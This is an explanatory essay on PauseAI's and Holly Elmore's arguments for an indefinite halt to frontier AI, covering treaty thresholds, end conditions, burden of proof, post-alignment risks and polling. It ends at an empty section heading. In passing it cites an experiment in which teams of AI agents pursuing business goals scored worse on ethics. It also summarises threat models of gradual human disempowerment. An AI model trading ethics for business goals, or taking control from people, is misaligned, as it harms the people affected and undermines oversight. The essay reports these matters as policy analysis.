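# The case made by PauseAI and Holly Elmore for pausing frontier AI even if alignment research stalls

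## What do PauseAI and Holly Elmore want paused, and until when?

PauseAI is an international movement that campaigns for a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful general-purpose artificial intelligence. The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, founded a separate organisation, PauseAI US, with the same central demand. Neither group sets an end date for the halt.

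Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the training runs meant to surpass them. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and nobody yet knows how to align it. Most people who favour slowing down want to give alignment researchers time. PauseAI and Elmore want that too, but they would keep the pause in place even if the research went nowhere, so it matters exactly what they would stop and on what terms they would let it restart.

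### From a six-month letter to two organisations

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. Some 30,000 people had signed by September, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the labs carried on. Meindertsma, who had worried about AI since reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, put his job running a software firm on hold and started PauseAI within two months of the letter.

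The letter also drew Elmore in. She had spent a decade organising in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and worked at the think tank Rethink Priorities. In The Inside View's interview *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she recalls that people in AI safety had always assumed the public would find the issue baffling and politicians would find it mad. Then polls showed strong support for regulation. Elmore expected her colleagues to change course, but they were less keen than she had hoped, so she took up the advocacy herself. Her first protest, outside Meta's building in San Francisco, drew 25 people. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she writes that she lost her job and eventually the community because of the work.

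PauseAI's chief executive is now Maxime Fournes, a former machine-learning engineer who led its French chapter (*Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*). Meindertsma chairs the board, according to PauseAI's staff list. Elmore is executive director of PauseAI US, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, April 2026). During 2026 PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of the American leadership. The discussion under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* preserves parts of its reasoning: PauseAI will criticise what people at AI companies do but not their character, while Elmore holds that working for those companies, or defending them, is simply wrong. The two groups disagree about manners and tactics, but they still ask for much the same thing to be paused.

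### Where the ceiling would be

PauseAI (2024) gives the most detailed version of the demand in a proposal dated 9 October 2024. It calls for a treaty that every UN member state would sign, and for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Developers would need the agency's approval before starting a large training run and again before releasing the result. For general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, the agency could give approval only if somebody could guarantee their safety.

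A system counts as "more powerful than GPT-4" if it meets any one of these tests:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
- its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations;
- its developers or regulators expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's.

PauseAI would exempt narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. Developers would have to apply for approval at a model size much lower than the ceiling. PauseAI suggests a billion parameters, which today would include models that run on a phone.

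This ceiling was about level with the most advanced models in 2023, but by late 2026 the leading models on sale are all far more capable than GPT-4. Under the proposal, no company could have trained them, or could now train even somewhat weaker replacements, without a safety guarantee that nobody can give. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4's training run took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, which puts GPT-4 itself over the compute limit. The capability test would cover the most models, because better methods now let quite small models beat the original GPT-4 with less computation than it needed.

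It is less clear whether anyone in the movement still means this literally. In the interview with The Inside View, Elmore defined a pause as a global, indefinite halt to AI "more advanced" than what exists now, meaning training that takes significantly more resources, so the baseline moves with the frontier. In its press release *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026), PauseAI Deutschland asks for a halt to the most powerful systems and says it does not want to abolish today's AI. Freezing AI at the present frontier and returning to the frontier of 2023 are quite different policies for AI companies and their users. The 2026 campaigning is closer to a freeze than the 2024 text is.

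Enforcement rests on the fact that frontier training is hard to hide. It takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, a handful of firms make them, and inspectors could track the chips, visit data centres, watch electricity use and reward whistleblowers. PauseAI concedes that this will get harder. Training costs keep falling, and the group foresees a day when someone could train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. It therefore suggests limits on publishing more efficient training methods, and on improvements in the chips themselves. These are much heavier demands than a ceiling on a few companies, and they follow fairly directly from leaving the end date open. (Improvements that pile up during a pause create the problem of overhang, which belongs with the costs of delay.)

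### What would end it

PauseAI wants the halt to last until developers know how to build such systems safely and the systems can be kept under democratic control. Solving alignment would meet only the first condition. PauseAI says that even if safe, controllable AI were possible, nobody should build or deploy it without strong democratic control, because a superintelligence is too powerful for one company or country to hold. If alignment turns out to be unsolvable, PauseAI writes in its proposal, "we should never allow training of such systems."

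PauseAI's halt would last until its conditions are met, unlike the six-month pause proposed in the March 2023 letter, which would have ended whether or not anyone had learned anything. If researchers are stuck, PauseAI's proposal has no fallback except to keep waiting.

Meindertsma set strict conditions from the start. In a 2023 article with Otto Barten, director of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, he argued that developers should cross the line only after a decisive solution to technical alignment. They also set further requirements, such as a way to combine humanity's conflicting values and a way to limit unforeseen side effects. It is hard to see how a regulator could check that these had been met. The 2024 text replaces them with "democratic control", which is hardly easier to test because PauseAI does not specify whether a United Nations vote would be enough, or the consent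 of parliament in the country where the data centre is located.

Elmore's own account of when a pause should end varies. The Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*, a short profile page, describes PauseAI US as working for a treaty that would hold until there is "representative oversight" and development can proceed safely, which are the same two conditions. In the interview, though, she said she would stop advocating a pause if safety were solved, and did not mention oversight. She was firmer about what should happen if it is not solved. Asked to imagine fifty years without a model larger than GPT-4, she replied that theoretical work might succeed in that time, or people might grow more confident that no assurance of safety is available in advance, and then perhaps the world would decide not to build this kind of technology. She granted that many people find this answer unsatisfying,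 but she could see no alternative to leaving a technology unbuilt if it would inevitably ruin the world.

PauseAI's present leaders describe the pause more as a means to an end. Matilda da Rui and Fournes call it "an instrument, not our end goal", and in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, they say they would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one turned up. This is compatible with wanting a pause whatever happens in alignment research, because a pause can prevent catastrophe by keeping dangerous systems from existing. But it does mean that nobody in PauseAI's leadership treats delay as good regardless of its results.

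### Alone or together

The proposal seems contradictory. PauseAI urges individual countries to act now, especially the United States, or even just California, since nearly all the leading companies are there. A few lines later, it argues that no country or company will give up its competitive advantage for long while others press ahead, and that only a global pause will work.

The two claims fit together if the national pause is a stopgap. Barten and Meindertsma described it that way in 2023. They wrote that the US and UK governments could stop the leading labs at very short notice, but that a treaty including China would have to follow in the medium term, and control of hardware after that. Da Rui and Fournes agree that a unilateral pause is not a long-term solution. How long a stopgap could last depends on how far behind the nearest foreign rival is, and PauseAI gives no figure for that.

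### The quarrel about timing

People who agree that a pause would be useful still disagree about when to use it. Much of that disagreement appeared in the AI Pause Debate, a series of invited essays on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2023. Elmore contributed an essay, as did Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI, who discussed the risks of a pause, and David Manheim, who described how one might work. The blogger Scott Alexander summarized the debate and sorted the possible pauses into types.

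One of his types was the surgical pause, a short halt timed for when safety research would gain most from it. The argument is roughly that a country can pause for only a limited number of months, because political will is scarce and rivals catch up, and that it is better to use those months late, when researchers can learn more by studying models that resemble the dangerous ones. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on AI risk for many years, holds a related view that slowing down matters more once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors than it does early on.

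Elmore thinks the surgical pause, a plan to stop just before AI becomes dangerous, is "crazy". Her main reply, in the interview with The Inside View, is that nobody knows where the danger begins, and anyone who could locate that point so precisely would already have solved much of the safety problem. A sensible pause therefore has to leave a margin for error by starting when it still looks premature. She also argues that governments move slowly, so campaigners have to begin asking for a policy years before they need it. Some of her colleagues in AI safety preferred to wait for a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to alarm everybody. Elmore expects such an accident would help, but only if organised people were already there to use it, and she does not count on getting one. She prefers the word "pause" for what she wants, but given how Alexander had divided up the options, she told him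 to put her under "stop".

Elmore's argument about the cliff works well against any plan that needs an exact date. It is weaker against Shulman, who needs only the claim that later months of a pause are worth more than earlier ones, and can hold that without knowing where the edge is. Against him, she has to rely on the political reply, which supports starting the campaign early. Whether the halt itself should start early is a separate question, and the answer depends on how much margin one thinks is prudent.

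Some of this has lost its force three years on. In July 2026, employees of the frontier companies wrote that their firms believe they may be close to automating AI research. By Shulman's argument, that is about when a pause should start. Someone who thought Elmore's call for a pause was premature in 2023 could agree with her now without changing their mind about anything else.

### The demand in late 2026

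In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning about extinction, and press attention surged. Fournes told supporters to drop everything and contact journalists and politicians. He suggested that Donald Trump negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, convene a summit to draft one, and that every other government act within its own borders and put pressure on Washington.

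The autumn's demonstrations followed that pattern. In Berlin, about 90 people rallied at the Brandenburg Gate on 1 November, the day before a government digital summit, and PauseAI Deutschland called on Germany to open treaty talks with other EU members and Britain. The French branch, Pause IA, called a march in Paris for 14 November from the American embassy to the Chinese one, a route that Boero (2026) described as highly symbolic in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*. According to *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*, a notice in L'Agenda Militant Indépendant, the date was chosen because Trump was due in China on the 18th to meet Xi and organisers planned marches in San Francisco, New York and Washington for the same day. The London march, on 21 November, went from the BBC to Downing Street. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street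 Over AI*, put attendance at around 1,000 and reported that speakers asked for a formal moratorium. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, reported only "hundreds" of marchers and said the speakers asked for stricter regulation.

If the figure of 1,000 is right, the London protests have grown, since da Rui and Fournes had earlier described 300 people there as the largest AI safety protest to date. "Hundreds" could mean no growth. Either way, the crowd is small for a demand of this size. The treaty did not come about. According to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejette une régulation mondiale de l’IA* (2026), from 19 November, Trump rejects global regulation and Xi wants to cooperate on safety. PauseAI US partly answers such disappointments by saying that it expects most of its good effect to come from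 making moderate measures easier to propose, whether or not there is a treaty.

Even employees of frontier AI companies now support moderate measures. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement, has 1,171 signatures from such employees, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Parts of it resemble PauseAI's own material. The signatories write that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that society may need the option to buy time. But they request only American support for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to use those tools, and they name no event that would require their use.

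Amodei went further, calling for a slowdown in September and outlining legislation for the frontier companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. But he opposes a general pause.

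Like the surgical pause, such a wait is short and comes at the step where AI starts to speed up its own development. If the testers find nothing alarming, the company goes ahead once the time is up. Under PauseAI's proposal, the company would wait until someone had shown that the next system is safe and that the public has control of it. If nobody ever showed this, the company would never go ahead.

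## Why pause if alignment research might make no progress?

Elmore accepts that a pause might never end, though she hopes for a better outcome. During the AI Pause Debate in September 2023, she argued that a pause gives alignment research a better chance and also allows for the possibility that alignment never happens. In *Pausing AI is progress*, a 2024 essay for the movement's newsletter, Elmore and De Simone likewise promise time to build AI properly; Felix De Simone was then organizing director of PauseAI US. So the claim that a pause is worth having even if the research fails is only one strand of their case. Laid out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

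1. Whoever builds a dangerous technology has to show that it is safe. If alignment research fails, nobody can show this, so the halt continues.
2. Even successful research would not settle who controls superintelligence or what becomes of everyone else. A pause gives people time to work on that too.
3. Society depends more on AI every year, so a later halt would be harder to bring about, and the upheaval in the meantime may affect which values shape the distant future.

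### The burden of proof

Elmore thinks the burden of proof should fall on AI companies, which would have to show that their product is safe enough before developing it. At present, they may continue until somebody proves it too dangerous. The difference matters most when nobody has proof either way, because companies can then keep training under the present rule but would have to stop under hers. If alignment research failed, that proof would still be missing, so her case for a pause doesn't depend on predicting whether the research will succeed.

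In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, Elmore says it would be nice to know what could end a pause, but that nobody owes AI companies a list of criteria for restarting. She says the companies owe the public a reasonable guarantee of safety.

In WXXI's *The movement to head off an AI catastrophe* (2026), a public television interview, Elmore recalled that some people once feared an experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, might create a black hole, and that CERN got the estimated chance down to about 10^-26. She would like that level of certainty about AI research. But the physicists could point out that cosmic rays had struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without harming it, and there is no comparable record for superintelligence.

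A pause "until it is safe" could amount to a permanent ban, because the safety of the most capable systems may be impossible to guarantee. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann 2026) collects results from computer science on how hard it is to verify that a system behaves as intended on every possible input. For ordinary feed-forward networks the problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method solves it efficiently in all large cases. For architectures that can run any program it is undecidable, so no general method exists. These are worst-case results, and engineers might still be able to check a particular, restricted system. But PauseAI wants a guarantee for the most capable general systems in open-ended use, where these results matter most.

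Großmann recommends continuous work rather than a ban: monitoring how AI affects society, reassessing which uses need restriction, and strengthening institutions. Someone can agree with Elmore that proof may never come and still reject a halt. The halt follows only if developers bear the burden of proof. Critics in the AI Pause Debate argued that because societies do not pause most new technologies, whoever wants a moratorium must show that its benefits clearly outweigh its drawbacks.

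Existing practice doesn't settle who should bear the burden of proof. Regulators make drug companies and aircraft makers prove safety first, but they leave most software firms alone. It makes more sense to ask which mistake would be worse. If a badly built superintelligence could kill everyone, and wrongly withholding one would only delay it, developers should have to prove safety first. Delay also does serious harm, as Matthew Barnett replied to Elmore and De Simone. This argument depends on the risk being large and permanent, so a reader who puts it near zero has no reason to shift the burden to developers.

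### Fifty years without an answer

When The Inside View asked Elmore about a fifty-year pause, she first answered tentatively. Later in the conversation, she said more firmly that if fifty years passed without progress, it would be clearer that one should stop. She was treating a lack of progress as evidence that the problem has no solution.

How strong that evidence would be depends on why the research failed. To use made-up numbers, suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that alignment is solvable. If fifty years of good research would have an 80% chance of solving a solvable problem, then fifty years of failure should lower that 50% to about 17%. But if the pause itself hampers the researchers, so that they would have only a 20% chance of solving a solvable problem, the same failure should lower it only to about 44%. So if a pause badly hampers alignment research, the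 failure of that research is only weak evidence that alignment is impossible.

Alignment research could plausibly stall during a pause. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that progress in alignment may come mostly from advances in frontier AI, because researchers need advanced models to study and could use them as assistants.

On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Elmore replies that it is suspicious that the favoured method of safety research also produces a product worth billions. She says researchers could start with the small models, which they do not yet understand. She told The Inside View that alignment theory was a marginal field before 2017, and that attention on the scale of CERN or the Manhattan Project might change its prospects. If everything else failed, she says, an international body could build the next model purely for research. She also suggests that if researchers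 can learn to make dangerous models safe only by building them, that may already be an admission that the models are too dangerous to build.

This last reply holds even if the critics are right about how alignment research works, so Elmore has no reason to concede if research stalls during a pause. But a lack of progress would not prove that alignment is impossible. After fifty years of work on theory and small models, the world might know little more than it does now about whether anyone can make superintelligence safe. Elmore has spoken of taking perhaps a century, then letting a truly representative vote of humanity decide whether to take the risk.

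### What alignment would leave unsolved

Elmore and De Simone call solving alignment "necessary but not sufficient" for resuming work on superintelligence. They imagine an aligned system that clearly makes better decisions than people do. People defer to it first on hard questions, then on laws and long-term plans, until it makes all the big decisions. They are alive and perhaps happy, but they have become "a domesticated species". The plausibility of this particular story matters little to Elmore and De Simone, who expect many others like it, including some that nobody has thought of.

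They therefore list seven further conditions that "might need to be met" before anyone even considers building superintelligence:

- National and global institutions have guardrails for its use, and people have strong reason to trust them.
- People have thought very carefully about its role and have plans to keep human decision-making in areas such as law and politics.
- They have weighed the plausible outcomes against an indefinite pause.
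- They have plans for adapting to its effects, such as global job loss.
- They have plans to keep it out of the control of private companies and of single countries.
- There is broad consensus for building it, for instance through a global referendum.
- The culture has shifted, so that people think harder about the future and count future generations in their moral circle.

These conditions respond to what writers on AI call post-alignment risks, the harms that could remain after researchers solve alignment. The plainest is concentrated power. An aligned system pursues the goals of the people who control it, and as *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out, those people may be thoughtless or malicious. Today the most powerful person in the world has no overwhelming advantage over the tenth most powerful, which helps protect everyone's liberties. With superintelligence, people might keep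 their rights only as long as its owners allowed it. One proposed remedy is to give everyone comparable AI in gradual steps. But governments would then have to agree on the pace, monitor the chips and stop anyone who jumped ahead, which is most of what they would need to do to enforce a pause.

Loss of control could also come slowly and without a malicious actor. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) observes that economies and states, even brutal ones, have always needed people, which gave people some influence over them. People would lose that influence if AI took over their roles. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this result as a catastrophe distinct from extinction, in which humans could stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any real say in where civilisation goes.

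There is a little evidence for the first stage of such a process. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, and for users who let the AI make moral judgements or personal decisions for them. The most common severe problem, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more frequent, though the mix of users giving feedback may have changed. Users also rated these conversations above average, which fits Elmore and De Simone's scenario, in which people hand over decisions willingly. But letting an AI write one's love letters is very different from letting it write laws, and Sharma and colleagues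 do not regard deference as harmful in itself.

Großmann also argues that alignment may not be enough, because a group of aligned systems may not be aligned as a whole. Großmann cites an experiment in which researchers built teams of AI agents from models trained to follow Anthropic's ethical principles. The teams met business goals better than single agents but scored worse on ethics. The result is suggestive at most, because nobody had established that the single agents were perfectly aligned.

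Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in stories of gradual disempowerment, societies slide towards disaster with no serious opposition, whereas history is full of conflict over new technology. This is a fair criticism, and PauseAI is an example of the resistance Jedlička expects. But resistance works best while people still have something to withhold, such as their labour, and *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that they will lose this leverage.

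Elmore also argues for a pause on grounds unrelated to alignment. In *Pausing AI is the only safe approach to digital sentience*, she writes that AI training may be creating minds that suffer. Scientists can infer something about other animals' pain from their behaviour because those animals share an evolutionary history with humans and have similar brains. Language models have neither, so their words might bear no relation to anything they feel. Elmore grants that people may never understand this better than they do now, and she concludes that the safe course is to stop creating such minds. A commenter replied that if larger models were off limits, people might run many more copies of weaker ones, which could also suffer. Elmore accepted this in principle but thought the benefits of having more time and creating fewer new kinds of mind would outweigh it. The objection is still serious, because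 a halt to frontier training leaves today's models running.

Apart from sentience, nearly everything in this part of the argument assumes that alignment research has succeeded. A plan for a superintelligence's role in politics, for example, is needed only if someone can align one. Post-alignment risks are a reason to continue a pause after a breakthrough. Without one, supporters of a pause can still appeal to the burden of proof. Since nobody knows whether the breakthrough will come, it makes sense to prepare for it. If it never comes, governance would be limited to adapting to the AI that already exists, weighing the case for never building more, and, as Elmore told the Future of Life Institute, working out how to make sure that the pause never ends.

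She and De Simone compare the time this would take to the Long Reflection, an idea from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord imagines that humanity first reaches safety and then takes its time to consider its ultimate values. The comparison makes a pause look safer than it would be, because a pause would begin with the knowledge already published, the chips in place and governments suspicious of each other.

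### The cost of waiting

In 2023 Elmore predicted that society would become "entangled" with advanced AI and would like using it, so people would be less willing to pause later, even if the danger were clearer. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) applies to AI agents a similar point that the political theorist Langdon Winner made in 1980, that people have by far the most choice about a technology when they first introduce it. Großmann suggests that AI could narrow this choice by changing the values by which people judge it, for instance by making them more comfortable with machines that act on their own. People who decide about superintelligence after twenty years of living with AI would then have opinions that AI helped to form.

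Elmore was half right, since people use AI far more than they did in 2023 but have not grown fonder of it. In March 2026 she told WXXI that she could say something provocative about AI one month and find everybody agreeing the next. If a pause is harder to introduce now, that is probably less because people like AI than because companies have reorganised their work around it and investors have put large sums into it.

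She also worries about lock-in, the possibility that the first transformative systems, or their owners, fix a set of values for a very long time. She told The Inside View that she would not want this to happen while many people had lost their jobs and any stake in society. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, she said that work organises people and guarantees their value to a community, and that a pause would give time to find out what could replace it. She fears that without that time, some groups might be shut out for generations.

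A pause could lock in values as well. Another commenter on Elmore's sentience article argued that a long moratorium would need a culture of caution, which might outlive the ban and discourage other ambitious ventures, such as settling space. Elmore agreed that the next decisions on AI will probably set the tone for later ones. She still preferred caution, because she thinks it is wrong to create minds that suffer but acceptable not to create happy ones.

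A freeze at the present frontier also would not end the entanglement, since companies could keep selling today's models and employers would keep finding uses for them. Elmore claimed in 2023 that a pause would keep existing harms from getting worse, but for job loss that now looks optimistic.

### What needs only time, and what needs work

Some benefits of a pause depend only on the pause holding. As long as nobody builds superintelligence, people can still decide either way, even if every government wastes the time. Once somebody has built it, they may not be able to go back. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open *option value*. It depends on how likely people are to learn something that changes their decision, and on how bad the wrong decision would be. If alignment research stalls completely, they may learn very little. A pause would still protect them from the danger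 each year, but the option to build later would be worth less because they would rarely have reason to use it.

Even this takes some effort, because inspectors have to keep watching the data centres and the chip makers. The other benefits, such as trustworthy guardrails, a plan for mass unemployment and a check on concentrated power, take far more effort, and a pause could last thirty years and end without any of them.

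Political progress since 2023 has not been encouraging. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI, which surprised and pleased Elmore, though she thought it rather soft. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. By March 2026 the Trump administration had tried to do "everything they can to eliminate state regulation", according to WXXI presenter Evan Dawson. New York did get a law on frontier developers, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed after PauseAI US urged its members there to phone her. *Against Coercion* (2026) concludes that every effort so far to slow AI down has failed.

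Preparations for living with advanced AI are also at an early stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and planning responses to AI-assisted cyberattacks, and calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Researchers are still working out how to measure a society's readiness. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of how vulnerable a society is and how well it could cope and adapt.

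Some who want to stop AI argue that people in a burning house should put out the fire first and then all have a say in what comes next. They have proposals for that later stage, including fairer ways to govern the pace of AI and a right to appeal to a human against important automated decisions, but they do not think a halt should wait for agreement on them. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a complete plan in advance, but a weaker one for a halt that might last fifty years. Unlike a fire, which mostly stays out once extinguished, a treaty needs governments to keep supporting it, and voters may tire of a ban if nobody can tell them what it is for.

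Three years of failure during a race may also be a poor guide to what governments would do in a pause. Officials spent those years trying to keep up with a technology that changed every few months, and a pause would stop those changes. If the US and China had stopped frontier training and let inspectors in, they would also have already built one of the hardest institutions on Elmore and De Simone's list. The opposing worry is that governments act when they are alarmed, and a successful pause would remove much of the alarm.

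The idea of buying time for society as well as for researchers has spread beyond PauseAI. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2026, after a security incident, that the company might have to slow AI development "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden". Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its bleak scenario of AI development, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. A fixed date puts some pressure on governments to prepare, but it may arrive before they are ready. PauseAI sets no date, so governments could put off preparing for decades while the halt continued.

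## Does the public want a pause, and would that count as consent?

A pause that might last for decades would need lasting public support, and Elmore has argued since 2023 that the public is already on her side. She also argues on moral grounds that, because a few companies are exposing everyone to a danger, everyone should decide whether to accept it. In February 2024 she told the Future of Life Institute podcast that technology executives sincerely believe in the danger but are more willing to take risks than most people, and that some expect a future so good that almost any gamble seems worthwhile.

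The public hasn't consented to the building of superintelligence just by using AI, though some people argue that it has. Someone using a chatbot may only want a shopping list, and many people use AI only because their colleagues and competitors do.

Elmore also said on the podcast that she would feel "a lot better about moving ahead" if people had first tried every safer way of answering the question and a truly representative world vote then favoured taking the risk. Elmore and De Simone include a global referendum among their conditions for building superintelligence. They argue that even an aligned system would follow somebody's values, and that a handful of billionaires should not choose whose.

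So consent could permit superintelligence as well as forbid it. This is hard to reconcile with the burden of proof. If developers must first show that a system is safe, a vote can't excuse them, yet in Elmore's account voters would be accepting a risk that nobody had removed. PauseAI's proposal avoids the problem by requiring both safety and democratic control.

A majority vote also isn't the kind of consent a surgeon needs. If 60% of humanity voted to build, the other 40% would face the same danger despite refusing it, and future generations would have had no say. Countries make decisions like this whenever they go to war, so a vote may be the best procedure available, but it gives the winners authority to act without everyone's consent.

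The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in" (full text in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Its signatories range from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist.

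These conditions are looser than PauseAI's. Scientists could reach a consensus without a guarantee, and "buy-in" might mean a referendum, an act of Congress or a series of favorable polls. Like PauseAI's halt, the prohibition has no end date, but it is narrower, since companies could keep training better models as long as they stopped short of superintelligence.

### The polls of 2023

Elmore's confidence in the public came partly from polls in the weeks after the March 2023 open letter. YouGov found 58% to 61% of American adults in favour of a pause, depending on the wording, and 19% to 23% against. On 14 April Rethink Priorities, Elmore's former employer, polled 2,444 US adults online about a pause on certain kinds of AI research. It estimated that 51% of the population would support a pause, 25% would oppose it, 20% would be neutral and 4% would be unsure. Rethink Priorities suggested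 that its more neutral framing might explain the lower support.

Elmore also cited a finding that 82% of Americans wanted to go slowly and deliberately with AI. That figure came from a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a new think tank. AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023) reported that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down. AIPI is not a neutral pollster, because its core mission, according to its later release *Poll*, is to show that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation.

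The letter asked for a six-month pause, and a poll in late August 2023 still found 58% support for one. Agreeing to a six-month pause is much easier than agreeing to an indefinite halt, and wanting AI development to go slowly is easier still.

### Slower or stopped

Most Americans still think AI is moving too quickly. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre NORC. In that survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same result for February, when 63% said too quickly, 2% said too slowly and 16% were unsure.

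But people who think AI is moving too fast may want it to slow down rather than stop. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. A September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Even Quinnipiac's 30% may want less than PauseAI does, since a company could evaluate a system in a few months without proving it safe.

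Another poll seems to contradict this. In Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of 2,000 adults supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The results probably differ because respondents in this poll rated each policy separately and could support several at once. In the full results, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), regulating AI like ordinary software was more popular than the pause. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavy regulation was their most popular option, so some must have supported both. Most people support a pause when they consider it alone, but far fewer choose it over a slowdown.

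Another question in the same poll comes closer to PauseAI's central claim. The pollsters described "superhuman AI", in effect superintelligence, and asked how it should be developed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said never and another 34% said only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. That makes 64% who would leave superhuman AI unbuilt for as long as safety research failed, although the pollsters did not ask whether they would still hold that view after thirty years.

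The two sets of answers are compatible. Someone can want today's AI to advance more slowly and also want superhuman AI delayed until it is proven safe. That position is closer to the Statement on Superintelligence than to a treaty that would return frontier AI to the level of GPT-4.

Supporters of a ban sometimes claim more than this. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible. But 16% wanted development either as quickly as possible or through normal business processes, and another 16% took no clear side.

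### From an answer to consent

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys with randomly recruited samples. Question wording affects how worried people appear, but negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. In Pew's survey, which offered a middle option, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option.

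Roser leaves out polls from opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can be badly wrong. One found that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%. YouGov's panel is opt-in, so the 2023 results deserve some caution. On the pace of AI, though, its recent figures are not far from Pew's. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast.

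The polls are weaker evidence of what people would give up for a pause. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development. Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development. But neither question mentioned a delayed cancer treatment or a fall in the value of someone's pension. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that AI is not at the front of most people's minds, and that around a fifth say they are not sure on some questions.

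People's fears about AI are also not all reasons for a pause. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. A halt to frontier training would not stop people from misusing today's models.

These worries were more common among people who knew more about AI, so they can't be dismissed as ignorance. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do. Of those who scored highest, 79% rated possible human extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored lowest. Among the high scorers, 91% also thought that curing diseases was a good reason to build AI as capable as human experts.

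Polls are better evidence that the public hasn't consented to superhuman AI than that it has agreed to a specific policy. An AI company can hardly claim public permission to build superhuman AI when nearly two-thirds of Americans say nobody should do so yet. But that doesn't amount to consent to PauseAI's proposed treaty, which would bring inspections, limits on research and downsides that no pollster described.

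It is also unclear whether people want to make the decision themselves. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, the most popular choices were international scientific organisations and national regulators, while technology companies came fourth. People may care more about having experts who are independent of the companies than about having a referendum.

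### The rest of the world

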